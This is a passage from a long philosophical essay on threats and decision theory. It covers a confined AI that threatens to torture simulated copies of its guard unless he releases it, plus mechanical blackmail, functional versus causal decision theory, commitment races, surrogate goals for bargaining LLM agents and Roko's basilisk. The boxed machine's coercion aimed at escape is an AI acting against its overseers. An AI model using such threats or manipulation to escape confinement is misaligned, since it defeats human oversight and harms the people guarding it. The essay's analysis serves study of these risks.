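so she should pay up to 67p. If she averages over her wakings instead, the expected value is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, or ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 50p. Anyone watching her would think that the Beauty who adds up used self-indication and the one who averages used self-sampling.

The same applies to Dave. If he chooses a policy for everyone in his position and adds up their suffering, he compares q × N × D with c. If he averages their suffering, he compares roughly q × D with c. So the dispute over probabilities can become a dispute over how much each additional copy matters to him. A selfish guard still faces this problem. Armstrong finds that selfish agents can behave in either way, depending on whether they identify themselves with a particular body or a particular psychology. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable concept.

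### Could it copy him through a text screen?

Many readers disputed that the machine could have copied Dave. It has seen only a few minutes of his typing, and one commenter compared recreating a person from that to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. The machine would need a detailed scan of Dave's brain, and if it could take one, it would not really be confined.

This is a good reason for a low q, but it doesn't remove the threat. Suppose the machine can't copy Dave and instead invents a million guards, each with a different made-up past. Dave can't tell whether his own past is one of the made-up ones. If the machine invents the same kinds of lives that real guards have, any particular set of memories is as likely to belong to a given invented guard as to the real one, so the formulas still hold. The machine needs to know only what people are like in general, which its designers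 may have taught it. The trillion people in Vice's version likewise have memories of their own lives.

Fitting in a thousand years of torture is a separate difficulty. If the real Dave refuses and switches the machine off ten seconds later, the machine has to run each copy at about three billion times normal speed. A commenter replied that the machine could commit itself to doing the torturing later, if it ever escaped by some other route. The threat would then depend on an escape that may never happen.

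### A copy's answer opens nothing

Another common reply was that the machine's argument is self-defeating. Dave has no power to open the box if he is inside it, and the machine can't torture him if he is outside, so he seems to have no reason to say yes in either case.

But a copy does have a reason to give in, because he can save himself from torture by doing so, as Dup could. The real Dave has no such reason, but he doesn't know that he is the real Dave.

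The reply works better as a point about credibility. Once Dave has refused, torturing his copies uses computing power that the machine could spend on its next escape attempt, and he can't check whether it tortured them. The machine would do better to make the threat and skip the torture. This is Schelling's problem again, and it makes a refusal less likely to lead to harm, unless Dave knows that the machine always keeps its word.

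One commenter proposed a test in which Dave asks the machine to hurt him immediately, for one minute, in a way no confined machine could, and promises to release it if it succeeds. If it hurts him, he knows he is a copy. If it doesn't, he learns very little, because a machine trying to deceive the real guard must keep every copy's experiences the same as his until they answer. This also undermines the argument that Dave must be the real guard because the machine would already be torturing him if it could.

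### Always pressing reset

Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so would never find himself in one. The machine has to simulate him accurately for the threat to frighten him, and an accurate simulation would show that he presses reset. He explained that the machine would therefore see no point in making the threat or carrying it out, so he wasn't relying on being quick enough to prevent the torture.

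For someone with this disposition, hearing the threat is evidence that the machine is bluffing. Suppose a machine able to copy him would threaten him one time in 1,000, and a machine unable to copy him always would. Hearing the threat then lowers a q of one in a billion to about one in a trillion. Under self-sampling with the narrow class, he can mostly ignore the possibility that he is a copy. Under self-indication, he still has an even chance of being a copy if the machine claims to have made a trillion of them.

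Yudkowsky's claim that he would never be in this situation has a gap. To learn that he would press reset, the machine may have to simulate him hearing the threat. The simulated Yudkowsky would then be in this situation, which leaves open what he should do.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study causal decision theorists who think they may be a predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, suppose you have an even chance of being the simulation that the predictor runs before filling the boxes. If you are, taking one box causes her to put in the million. If you aren't, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

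0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and even a causal decision theorist should do it, provided that he cares about the money the real person receives.

The same argument gives a simulated guard a reason to press reset. If the machine is testing whether the threat would work, his refusal causes it to leave the real guard alone. He has this reason only if he cares about the real guard. If the machine also tortures test subjects who refuse, a selfish guard has a reason to give in.

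Wei Dai, a forum contributor known for his work on decision theory, described a nastier version. The machine could tell Dave that it has already simulated his decision and tortured or spared his copies according to the result. A causal decision theorist who is sure that he is the original can ignore the copies, because nothing he does, including pressing reset, will change what happened to them. But if he might be the simulation that settles their fate, refusing could cause the torture. In this version, Cooper and colleagues' reasoning favours release, so its conclusion depends on how the machine responds to a simulated refusal.

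Other readers doubted how many people Yudkowsky's answer could protect. One suggested that the machine might copy people who resemble him in most ways but don't press reset. He is unlikely to be one of them, though he may still care what happens to them. In another exchange, a reader announced that he would destroy any machine that tried this, and someone imagined it apologising and asking him to send Dave back. Dave is already sweating when the machine finishes its speech, and a machine that can simulate him knows that too. (The next case takes up the general question of whether a policy of refusing threats pays.)

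### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

A commenter then changed the threat so that a copy can't save himself. If the real guard refuses, the machine will create millions of simulated people, who needn't resemble him, put each of them through this conversation, and torture them all whatever they answer. If the real guard releases the machine, it will create nobody.

Under causal decision theory, a selfish guard should clearly refuse. His answer changes nothing if he is simulated. If he is real, he is safe from this torture, and saying yes would release a dangerous machine.

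Under evidential decision theory, he considers what his answer would reveal. If he refuses, he can be sure that the real guard refused, because he is either the real guard or a simulation that exists only because the real guard refused. The machine has then created, or is about to create, millions of simulated people, and he is almost certainly one of them. If he says yes, he may well be the real guard, and the machine may never create anyone. The commenter concluded that an evidential decision theorist has a serious problem.

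How serious the threat is depends on who the simulated people are. Suppose Dave believes the threat completely and the machine would create a million simulated people. They might be exact copies of Dave, who always answer as he does, or strangers who each have the same 50% chance of saying yes as the real guard, independently of everyone else. These figures are again illustrative.

| Dave's answer | Chance of torture, exact copies | Strangers, self-sampling | Strangers, self-indication |
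|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 in 3 | 99.9998% |
| Refuse | 99.9999% | 99.9998% | 99.9998% |

If the simulated people are exact copies of the guard, then Dave saying yes means the real guard also says yes, so nobody is simulated and evidential decision theory strongly favours release. If they are strangers, it favours release only under self-sampling. Under self-indication, Dave's answer doesn't change the chance that he is simulated, so he may as well refuse. The commenter's claim that the simulated people needn't resemble the guard therefore depends on an assumption about self-location as well as on evidential decision theory.

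The self-sampling column is also odd because Dave's answer seems to give him information about what the real guard did, even though the strangers' answers have no connection with the real guard's. Critics of self-sampling have a similar example, in which a woman alone in the world sees a boulder rolling towards a puppy and resolves to create a trillion people unless it swerves. If her reference class includes those people, self-sampling makes her almost certain that the boulder will swerve, because otherwise she would probably have been one of the trillion. Most people would expect the boulder to hit the puppy.

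## A blackmailer who can predict whether her victim will pay

The guard who always presses reset is counting on the machine to predict his answer and so not make the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares test that assumption in a problem they call mechanical blackmail, which involves no copies or tiny probabilities.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but not the scandal, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are never wrong. The program then notifies him by letter. If he receives the letter, should he pay?

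### With the letter in hand

A causal decision theorist treats it as settled that the program is running. Paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000, so he pays.

An evidential decision theorist asks which act would be better news, given that the letter has come. He would expect to lose $1,000 if he learned that he was going to pay, and $1,000,000 if he learned that he was going to refuse, so he pays too. The blackmailer can follow both arguments, so she knows that she can safely send letters to both people.

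A functional decision theorist asks what his decision procedure should produce when someone gives it the letter as input. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so he compares two situations:

1. If the procedure produces "pay", she foresees it and starts the program, and he loses $1,000.
2. If it produces "refuse", she foresees that instead and never starts the program, and he loses nothing.

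He therefore refuses, even while holding the letter. With a perfect predictor he will never actually hold it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he does use the letter as evidence, even though he seems to ignore it, because it tells him which input to think about. But he doesn't treat its arrival as fixed when he compares the two outputs, since a different output would have meant no letter. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the general method as choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make. They call a theory "updateless" if it picks the policy before taking the actual observation into account.

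Before the blackmailer made her prediction, the other two theorists would both have paid for a binding contract to refuse, if offered one. All three can therefore agree that it is best to be the kind of person who refuses, but they disagree about whether that gives you a reason to refuse once the letter has come.

Evidential decision theorists sometimes give in when causal decision theorists refuse. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems, you have heard a rumour that termites are about to do $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to ask for $1,000. She says she sent the letter because either the rumour is false and you will pay, or it is true and you won't. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that he has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on whether they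 have termites.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Someone disposed to refuse then has an expected loss of $10,000. Someone disposed to pay has the same expected loss from termites, but also gets the letter 99% of the time and sends $1,000, which adds $990. So a predictor can take money from an evidential decision theorist without threatening him.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes threatens the wrong person. Suppose she threatens everyone who would pay, and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. A payer always loses $1,000, while a refuser has a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $900, so refusing is still slightly better. They add that a functional decision theorist would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since 0.011% of $1,000,000 is only $110.

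It is more natural to let her err in both directions. Say she threatens a refuser with probability e and a payer with probability 1 − e. The expected losses are then:

- policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000
- policy of paying: (1 − e) × $1,000

Refusing is the better policy only when e is below 1,000 / 1,001,000, or 1/1,001. If the harm is D dollars instead of a million, the limit is 1,000 / (D + 1,000).

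| Threatened harm | Highest error rate at which refusing is the better policy |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,001 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in a million |
| $1 trillion | about 1 in a billion |
| $1 quadrillion | about 1 in a trillion |

A blackmailer who is right about people 99% of the time is an extraordinary judge of character, yet refusing her is the better policy only if the harm is less than 99 times the price. As the harm grows, the highest error rate at which refusing is still better falls towards zero. A policy of refusing threats therefore doesn't by itself stop the size of the harm from dominating the decision. A functional decision theorist who allows for any fixed rate of error will give in to a large enough threat, as the listener in the kitchen did.

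### When refusal is better at every size

The calculation above assumes that the blackmailer always punishes refusers and never punishes payers. The general condition below drops both assumptions. We derived it ourselves rather than taking it from Yudkowsky and Soares.

Let a be the probability that a person disposed to refuse receives a threat, and b the probability that a person disposed to pay receives one. As before, r is the chance of punishment after refusing and s the chance of punishment after paying, but now only among people who have received a threat. With c as the price and D as the harm, the expected losses are:

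- policy of refusing: a × r × D
- policy of paying: b × c + b × s × D

So refusing is the better policy when

(a × r − b × s) × D < b × c.

The product a × r is the overall rate at which refusers suffer the punishment, including those who are never threatened, and b × s is the same rate for payers. If refusers suffer it no more often than payers, and payers sometimes receive threats, then the left-hand side is zero or negative and the right-hand side is positive, so refusing is better however large the harm D is.

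If refusers suffer the punishment more often than payers, paying is the better policy whenever the threatened harm exceeds the break-even value of b × c / (a × r − b × s). When a and b are equal, this becomes c / (r − s), the kitchen formula for a speaker you know to be genuine. So a reputation for refusing helps only if it changes who gets threatened.

The following simulators are invented, and each asks for one unit.

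| Simulator | Refusers: threatened, then punished | Payers: threatened, then punished | Overall punishment, refusers and payers | Refusing is the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts perfectly and keeps his promises | 0%, – | 100%, 0% | 0% and 0% | at every size |
| Makes mistakes but never punishes payers | 1%, 50% | 99%, 0% | 0.5% and 0% | below 198 units |
| Makes mistakes and punishes some payers | 1%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.5% and 0.99% | at every size |
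| Threatens everyone and punishes every refuser, whatever he gains by it | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 100% and 0% | below 1 unit |
| Punishes everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100% and 100% | at every size |
| Ordinary fraud who can neither predict nor punish | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0% and 0% | at every size |

The first simulator is harmless to refusers only because he never makes a mistake. If he mistook one refuser in a trillion for a payer and punished that one, the break-even harm would be about a trillion units, and he could threaten more than that. If he predicts your choice by running copies of you, as the confined machine might, the copies that refuse may still suffer.

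Refusing the third simulator is safe because he is less trustworthy than the second. He threatens payers 99 times as often as refusers, so even if he breaks only a small share of his promises, payers end up worse off than refusers. The same would be true of a simulator who kept his word each time but made new demands until something went wrong.

A listener in a kitchen can't tell which kind of speaker he is dealing with, so he has to choose a policy by adding up the possible punishments from every kind. Suppose one speaker in a trillion is of the fourth kind and the rest are frauds. Refusers then have a one-in-a-trillion chance of punishment and payers have none, which gives a break-even harm of a trillion units. The frauds make paying a waste of money nearly every time, but they don't punish anyone, so they don't remove this difference in risk. Simulators who predict perfectly don't remove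 it either, and only speakers who treat payers worse than refusers could.

### Why he would carry it out

Schelling's problem was that once a threat has failed, the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out. The blackmailer's program solves this because, by the time her victim refuses, she can no longer choose whether to carry out the threat.

Most ways of binding yourself are weaker than this. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment between agents, notes that contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce. Software agents could show each other their source code before they deal, but one might change its code afterwards.

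The program also makes the blackmailer careful. Let q be the probability she gives to her victim's paying. Starting the program gains her $1,000 if he pays and costs her $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so it is worth her while only if

q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000,

which means that q has to be above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Anyone with even a modest reputation for stubbornness is too risky a target.

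A simulator who loses almost nothing by tormenting people has much less reason to be careful about whom he threatens. If he loses a thousandth as much by punishing a refuser as he gains from a payment, he profits from threatening anybody with more than about a 0.1% chance of paying. If he loses nothing, he may as well threaten everyone. He then resembles the fourth simulator in the table, whom no policy of refusing can deter. The advice never to negotiate with blackmailers is therefore seriously limited, because it works best when a failed threat also hurts the blackmailer.

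It is less clear that such a simulator would carry out the threat. He will if he has used a program to bind himself to it. If he punishes because he enjoys it, he might well punish payers too, which raises s and weakens the case for paying.

### Threats and trades

A person who refused every demand would also miss many useful deals, so a threat-resistant policy has to distinguish threats from offers of trade. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threat as someone's announcement that he will harm you unless you give something up, when he would otherwise have no interest in the harmful act.

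A neighbour who loves playing the drums at night offers to stop for £10. This is a trade, because he would have played anyway. A second neighbour has no interest in music, but he hears that you pay for quiet, so he buys a drum kit and makes the same offer, which is a threat. Both make the same noise and ask for the same sum, but you can tell them apart by what each would do if he knew you would never pay. The first would still play, while the second would never have bought the drums.

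The test is harder to apply when motives are mixed or hidden. The second neighbour, for example, might have enjoyed drumming a little. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a machine that rewrites its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail. Blackmailers who knew this would probably leave it alone. But the machine would still want to be able to bribe some enemies into becoming allies, and a rule that forbids paying blackmailers but allows these bribes is difficult to write.

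The same question applies to the voice in the kitchen. If the simulator was going to torment you anyway, as part of an experiment, and will stop for ten pounds, he is offering you a trade. Predicting that you would refuse wouldn't have kept him away, so by paying you would just be buying an end to the torment.

### Racing to commit

If a known policy of refusal can stop a blackmailer, she can also defeat the victim by publicly committing to start the program whatever she predicts. A victim who learns of this before committing himself does best to pay. If he commits to refusing first and she learns of it, she does best to leave him alone. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the program runs and both lose $1,000,000.

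Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this is a general hazard for agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. His standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has done the same, in which case they crash.

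Kokotajlo counts a side as committing "first" if it commits before learning of the other side's commitment, even if the other side committed earlier in time. Each side therefore has a motive to commit before it has thought very hard or found out much about the other, and it may commit to something foolish. Both would gain if they both waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing while the other waits.

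Two parties who only want to resist bullies can still end up fighting if they disagree about what bullying is. Kokotajlo mentions two standard formulas for a fair bargain, which can conflict. In an invented example, Ann and Ben can divide £100, but a rule prevents Ben from keeping more than £60. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them £50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is £100 for Ann and £60 for Ben, so she gets £62.50 and he gets £37.50. If Ben has sworn to punish anyone who demands more than the Nash solution allows, and Ann has sworn the same about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will see the other as the aggressor.

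An obvious objection is that people rarely destroy each other in this way. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program could do it by altering its own code. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Luckily, she couldn't make the threat binding. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

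Later work looks for commitments that do less harm when they conflict. One kind is the conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate if the other side makes a matching promise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that such promises can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. But each side must reveal its strategy or code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that "renegotiate". If their default choices would clash, both programs switch to an outcome that is at least as good for each side as the clash.

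*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Two drivers might fail to agree on a compromise because each expects to win. They can still agree in advance to play a replacement game, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and both are bound to act on the result.

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the replacement |
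|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whoever would have won still wins, and nobody is worse off. The better payoffs are possible because the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself nothing. He would never do this in the ordinary game, but if the first driver hands over 3 of the 8, they get 5 and 3. When both write "dare", they toss a weighted coin and really crash 5 times in 12. Otherwise they both swerve, so the average payoff is −2.

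This shows that the drivers can make a binding agreement without first settling who would have won the race. It doesn't model the race itself, because they have to agree before either throws out the wheel. A listener in a kitchen would have trouble making such an agreement with a simulator.

### Giving the threatener a harmless target

One person can sometimes arrange something similar without the other's agreement. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent adopt an extra goal that means nothing to it, in the hope that blackmailers will threaten that goal instead of what it really values.

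In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct the software agent that bargains for him to treat Alice burning $100 as being just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this instruction doesn't reduce Alice's chance of success, so she has no reason to resist it.

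The agent has to take the harmless threat exactly as seriously as the real one, and Alice has to believe that it does. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in language models, using 101 invented scenarios. Asking a model to adopt the goal worked much worse than training it on examples. They got about the same results as training by having the model work in three separate steps, in which it detected the harmless threat, translated it into an ordinary one and then responded.

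A surrogate goal doesn't save Bob any payments, since his agent gives in as often as before, and only makes the refusals less dangerous. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that each side may not know how attractive the different threats are to the other. A human listener would have a more basic problem, because he would have to dread the deletion of a worthless file as much as torment, and a simulator who could read his mind would see that he didn't.

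### Does a good policy make the act rational?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that refusing the blackmailer is a mistake. He imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face anything like this again, so refusing won't deter anyone. He says it doesn't help you that refusers seldom get blackmailed, because you already have been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

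Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse lose everything. Over whole lives, refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters, but that depends on who else is around. If somebody punished people for following functional decision theory, it would be a bad theory to follow.

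Yudkowsky and Soares accept the last point, but they claim success only in "fair" problems, where what happens to you depends on what you do in the problem and not on the theory that led you to do it. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

One of Schwarz's examples suggests that the problem goes beyond unfair punishment. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under functional decision theory, you should therefore have children and be miserable. A causal decision theorist in the same position would stay childless and enjoy his life.

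Schwarz would instead get the benefits of refusal from the victim's own desires. A causal decision theorist with enough pride, or a vengeful streak, would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit. Refusing is then the best act by his own standards, and blackmailers who know him leave him alone. This fits ordinary life well, but his aversion to submitting has to be strong enough to outweigh the threat. The victim of mechanical blackmail must mind submitting at least as much as he would mind losing another $999,000, the difference between the harm and the price. If a simulator threatened him with a quadrillion units of torment, he would have to mind submitting about as much as he minds the torment.

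William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, separates the act from the disposition. In chess, the rules determine who has won, but you play better if you follow maxims about openings and rooks than if you think only about checkmate. Similarly, he says, you can use causal decision theory to judge anything, including acts and characters. This extends the compromise already described for Newcomb's problem to blackmail. The disposition is rational and the act isn't, which is consistent because the two verdicts concern different things.

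MacAskill presses the point with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else. A functional decision theorist takes the left box, because people whose decision procedure produces "left" almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill replies that when you know for certain what will happen if you take each option, you should take the better one, and that any theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

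Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He thinks it fair to judge a policy by how it does across everything that might have happened, because the case specifies the predictor's error rate. By that standard, taking the left box does better in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Someone who complains about the remaining case is like a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and calls the bet irrational.

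MacAskill had already objected to this standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both avocado and hummus and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that you shouldn't order avocado just because your earlier beliefs favoured it. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn. The policy that looked best before the tasting was to eat whichever you turned out to like, so you order hummus.

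That answers the sandwich, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about Bomb. One side is asking which policy would have been best to have, while the other is asking what to do with the boxes as they are. The second question seems the more natural reading of "what should I do now?", and a person who follows MacAskill's view gives up nothing they could still gain by refusing.

The dispute also matters less for enormous threats than for moderate ones. Even in Bomb, taking the left box is the better policy only if burning to death is less than about 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. If the harm is worse than that, a functional decision theorist pays the $100 too. He would also pay Schwarz's blackmailer if the ruin were bad enough given her error rate. So if a simulator can threaten any amount of harm, and punishes refusers even slightly more often than payers, a large enough threat makes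 functional decision theory, though best known for refusing blackmail, recommend paying, as its critics do.

A commenter under MacAskill's critique pointed out that the confined guard's doubt about who he is can also arise in Bomb, if the predictor's simulation saw a bomb too. A man who cares only about himself should then take the right box, because a simulation ends whichever box it chooses, while the left box will kill him if he is real. Another commenter objected that the man would have wanted to commit himself to the left box before he opened his eyes. The first commenter agreed, but pointed out that the man hadn't made that commitment.

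## A simulator who has sent no message, and rivals who may want the opposite

The blackmailer at least told her victim what she wanted in her letter. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a threatener who doesn't exist yet and has sent no message. The victim has to work out for himself that someone may be threatening him and what they want.

### What Roko posted

Yudkowsky had proposed that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would share after a good deal of moral progress. Roko reasoned that such a machine would do so much good that it would want to have existed sooner. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to human survival but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would bring in more money and make the machine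 more likely to be built. It would be especially interested in people who had thought about this argument, since they could have predicted what it would do. Some of them would be dead by then, so in retellings it usually punishes simulations of them.

The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Alice lives earlier, but she has read Bob's program and is certain that he will exist one day. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. She seems to have a reason to leave him the money, although he has never spoken to her.

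Many people later mistook Roko's post for an appeal for donations, an error Rob Bensinger corrected in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Roko thought the argument showed that nobody should build such a machine. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

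Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. One of his reasons was that, according to Roko, someone at the institute was having nightmares about the idea. The other was that distant blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted anyone knew enough to do so.

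The ban convinced outsiders that LessWrong's members believed the argument. In 2014 Slate called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to the Alignment Forum page, other users had generally rejected it from the start, and the only evidence anyone has offered to the contrary is the ban itself.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about this particular machine. He had feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in hearing about it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as giving "probability ~0" to a friendly machine that tortures people for not helping it, and as calling the deletion "a huge mistake". This is his own account, written after years of ridicule, but it fits fairly well with his 2010 comment, in which he discussed distant blackmailers in general and doubted that anybody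 could yet fall victim to one.

### What would have to be true

Roko's argument gives you a reason to help only if all of these hold:

1. Somebody eventually builds a machine that can punish you, or can punish a simulation that you care about or might be.
2. The machine's goals allow it to torture people for the sake of its own earlier arrival.
3. It carries out the punishment even though the donations it wanted are now in the past.
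4. Whether it would really punish you makes a difference to what you do today.
5. You would give in to the threat, and the machine can work this out.
6. Helping makes punishment less likely once you have counted everyone else who might punish you.

Yudkowsky thought the third was the most obvious weakness. By the time the machine exists, torture uses up resources and can't change how much anybody gave. A machine that follows causal decision theory will therefore leave everyone alone, whether or not they paid. The blackmailer in the last case got round this problem by starting a program she couldn't stop, but Roko's machine can't bind itself before anyone has built it.

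The simulator might instead follow something like functional decision theory, and punish because people could have predicted that it would. The third assumption can then hold, but only if the fourth does too. The fourth is much harder to defend, because you have read only a forum post about the simulator, whereas Alice had read Bob's program.

Suppose 1,000 people read the post and ten of them donate out of fear. The post is the same whether or not the machine will really punish anyone, so the same ten people donate either way. A machine that punishes refusers therefore spends resources on torture without gaining any extra donors. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2014 that a blackmailing machine would much prefer you to believe the threat without its having to carry it out. You would need very detailed knowledge of the machine to rule out such a bluff, and he thought nobody on Earth had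 enough to become a victim even on purpose.

The fifth assumption fails for anyone with a settled policy of refusal. But as the last case showed, such a policy protects you only if refusers don't suffer more often than payers.

One reader suggested a version that needs no unusual decision theory. People build a machine that punishes everyone who didn't help build it, because each of them fears that someone else will build it. The machine punishes because its builders designed it to, whether or not it gains anything. This repairs the third assumption, and the fourth if the design is public. But the threat now comes from living people, who can talk to each other and agree to stop, and you would probably have heard of them.

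If a simulator gains nothing by punishing afterwards, a calculating one won't do it. Others might still punish because they enjoy it, because of a fault in their design or for some reason nobody has thought of. You can't rule them out completely, but it is hard to say whom they would punish.

### A rival for every simulator

The anthropologist Beth Singler compares Roko's argument with Pascal's wager in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion. The oldest reply to Pascal, that a rival god may want the opposite, applies to Roko too. Yudkowsky's example of a rival is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Some readers of Roko's post imagined a second machine whose purpose is to prevent the first and which might punish the first machine's helpers.

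The reply is that the effect of paying in the earlier formula is zero. Simulators who punish refusers make it positive and those who punish payers make it negative, but the two groups are supposed to balance. If they do, you should keep your money however large the harm is.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Pascal's Mugging* that this was too easy. With finite stakes, the probabilities have to match exactly to cancel out, and there is no reason to expect that they do. Any difference between them, however tiny, gets multiplied by the harm.

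He is right that the difference matters, but it can favor either paying or refusing. Suppose your credence that a simulator exists who cares whether you pay is 10⁻¹², and that such a simulator would punish refusers 1% of the time. The table shows how paying one unit changes your expected utility. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that he punishes payers | Effect of paying | Harm of 10¹⁵ | Harm of 10¹⁸ | Harm of 10²¹ |
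|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999% | +0.00001 | −0.99 | +9 | +9,999 |
| 1% | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.001% | −0.00001 | −1.01 | −11 | −10,001 |

In the first row, you should pay if the threatened harm is above the break-even point of 10¹⁷ units. In the last row, you should refuse every threat, and a bigger threat gives you more reason to refuse. The rows differ by two thousandths of a percentage point, which is far too small a difference for anyone to estimate about a simulator who has never sent a message. Increasing the harm makes it more important to know which row you are in, but doesn't help you find out.

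The table also assumes that both kinds of punishment are equally bad. If a rival would punish payers a thousand times as severely, he counts for as much as a rival who is a thousand times as likely. Nobody has told you how severe either punishment is, so you have to guess the severity as well as the probability of each.

### Is the effect zero, or merely unknown?

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause near-infinite suffering, if the rulers of the universe are programmed strangely enough. People type them anyway, because nothing connects the letters with causing suffering any more than with preventing it. This is the strongest argument for a value of exactly zero. For every story in which typing them does harm, there is an opposite one in which it does equal good, and you have no evidence favouring either.

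But a lack of evidence leaves the two stories equally likely only if they started out equally likely. A complexity prior favors shorter programs, so if a program for "punish those who refuse" is one bit shorter than a program for "punish those who pay", it is twice as likely. Which program is shorter can depend on the programming language used to measure length, and that choice is largely arbitrary. So a person who insists on exact probabilities may pay or refuse because of the language they chose.

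Being unsure of the sign doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose you think there is a 50.1% chance that the effect of paying is +0.00001 and a 49.9% chance that it is −0.00001. The average effect is +0.00000002, a five-hundredth of the figure in the first row. The break-even harm therefore rises from 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁹ units, and a listener who fears a larger harm should still pay.

Alternatively, you can admit that you don't know the effect of paying and represent it with a range, as Weatherson did for Dr. Evil. If the effect could be anything from −0.00001 to +0.00001 and the harm is 10²¹ units, paying is somewhere between 9,999 units better than refusing and 10,001 units worse. Expected utility then doesn't settle whether to pay. Most sensible people would probably refuse, because the ten pounds is the only loss they can be sure of. That is a reasonable rule for acting in ignorance, but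 it needs its own defence, because the ten pounds is only one unit, which is very small beside a range of 20,000.

When a simulator has sent no message, I think we usually don't know whether doing what it might want has positive or negative expected value. Treating that value as zero is justified when you can describe the symmetry that makes the possibilities cancel, as with the letters on the keyboard. Roko's machine isn't quite like that, because agents who want something more often punish people who get in their way than people who help them.

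### How much a spoken threat would tell you

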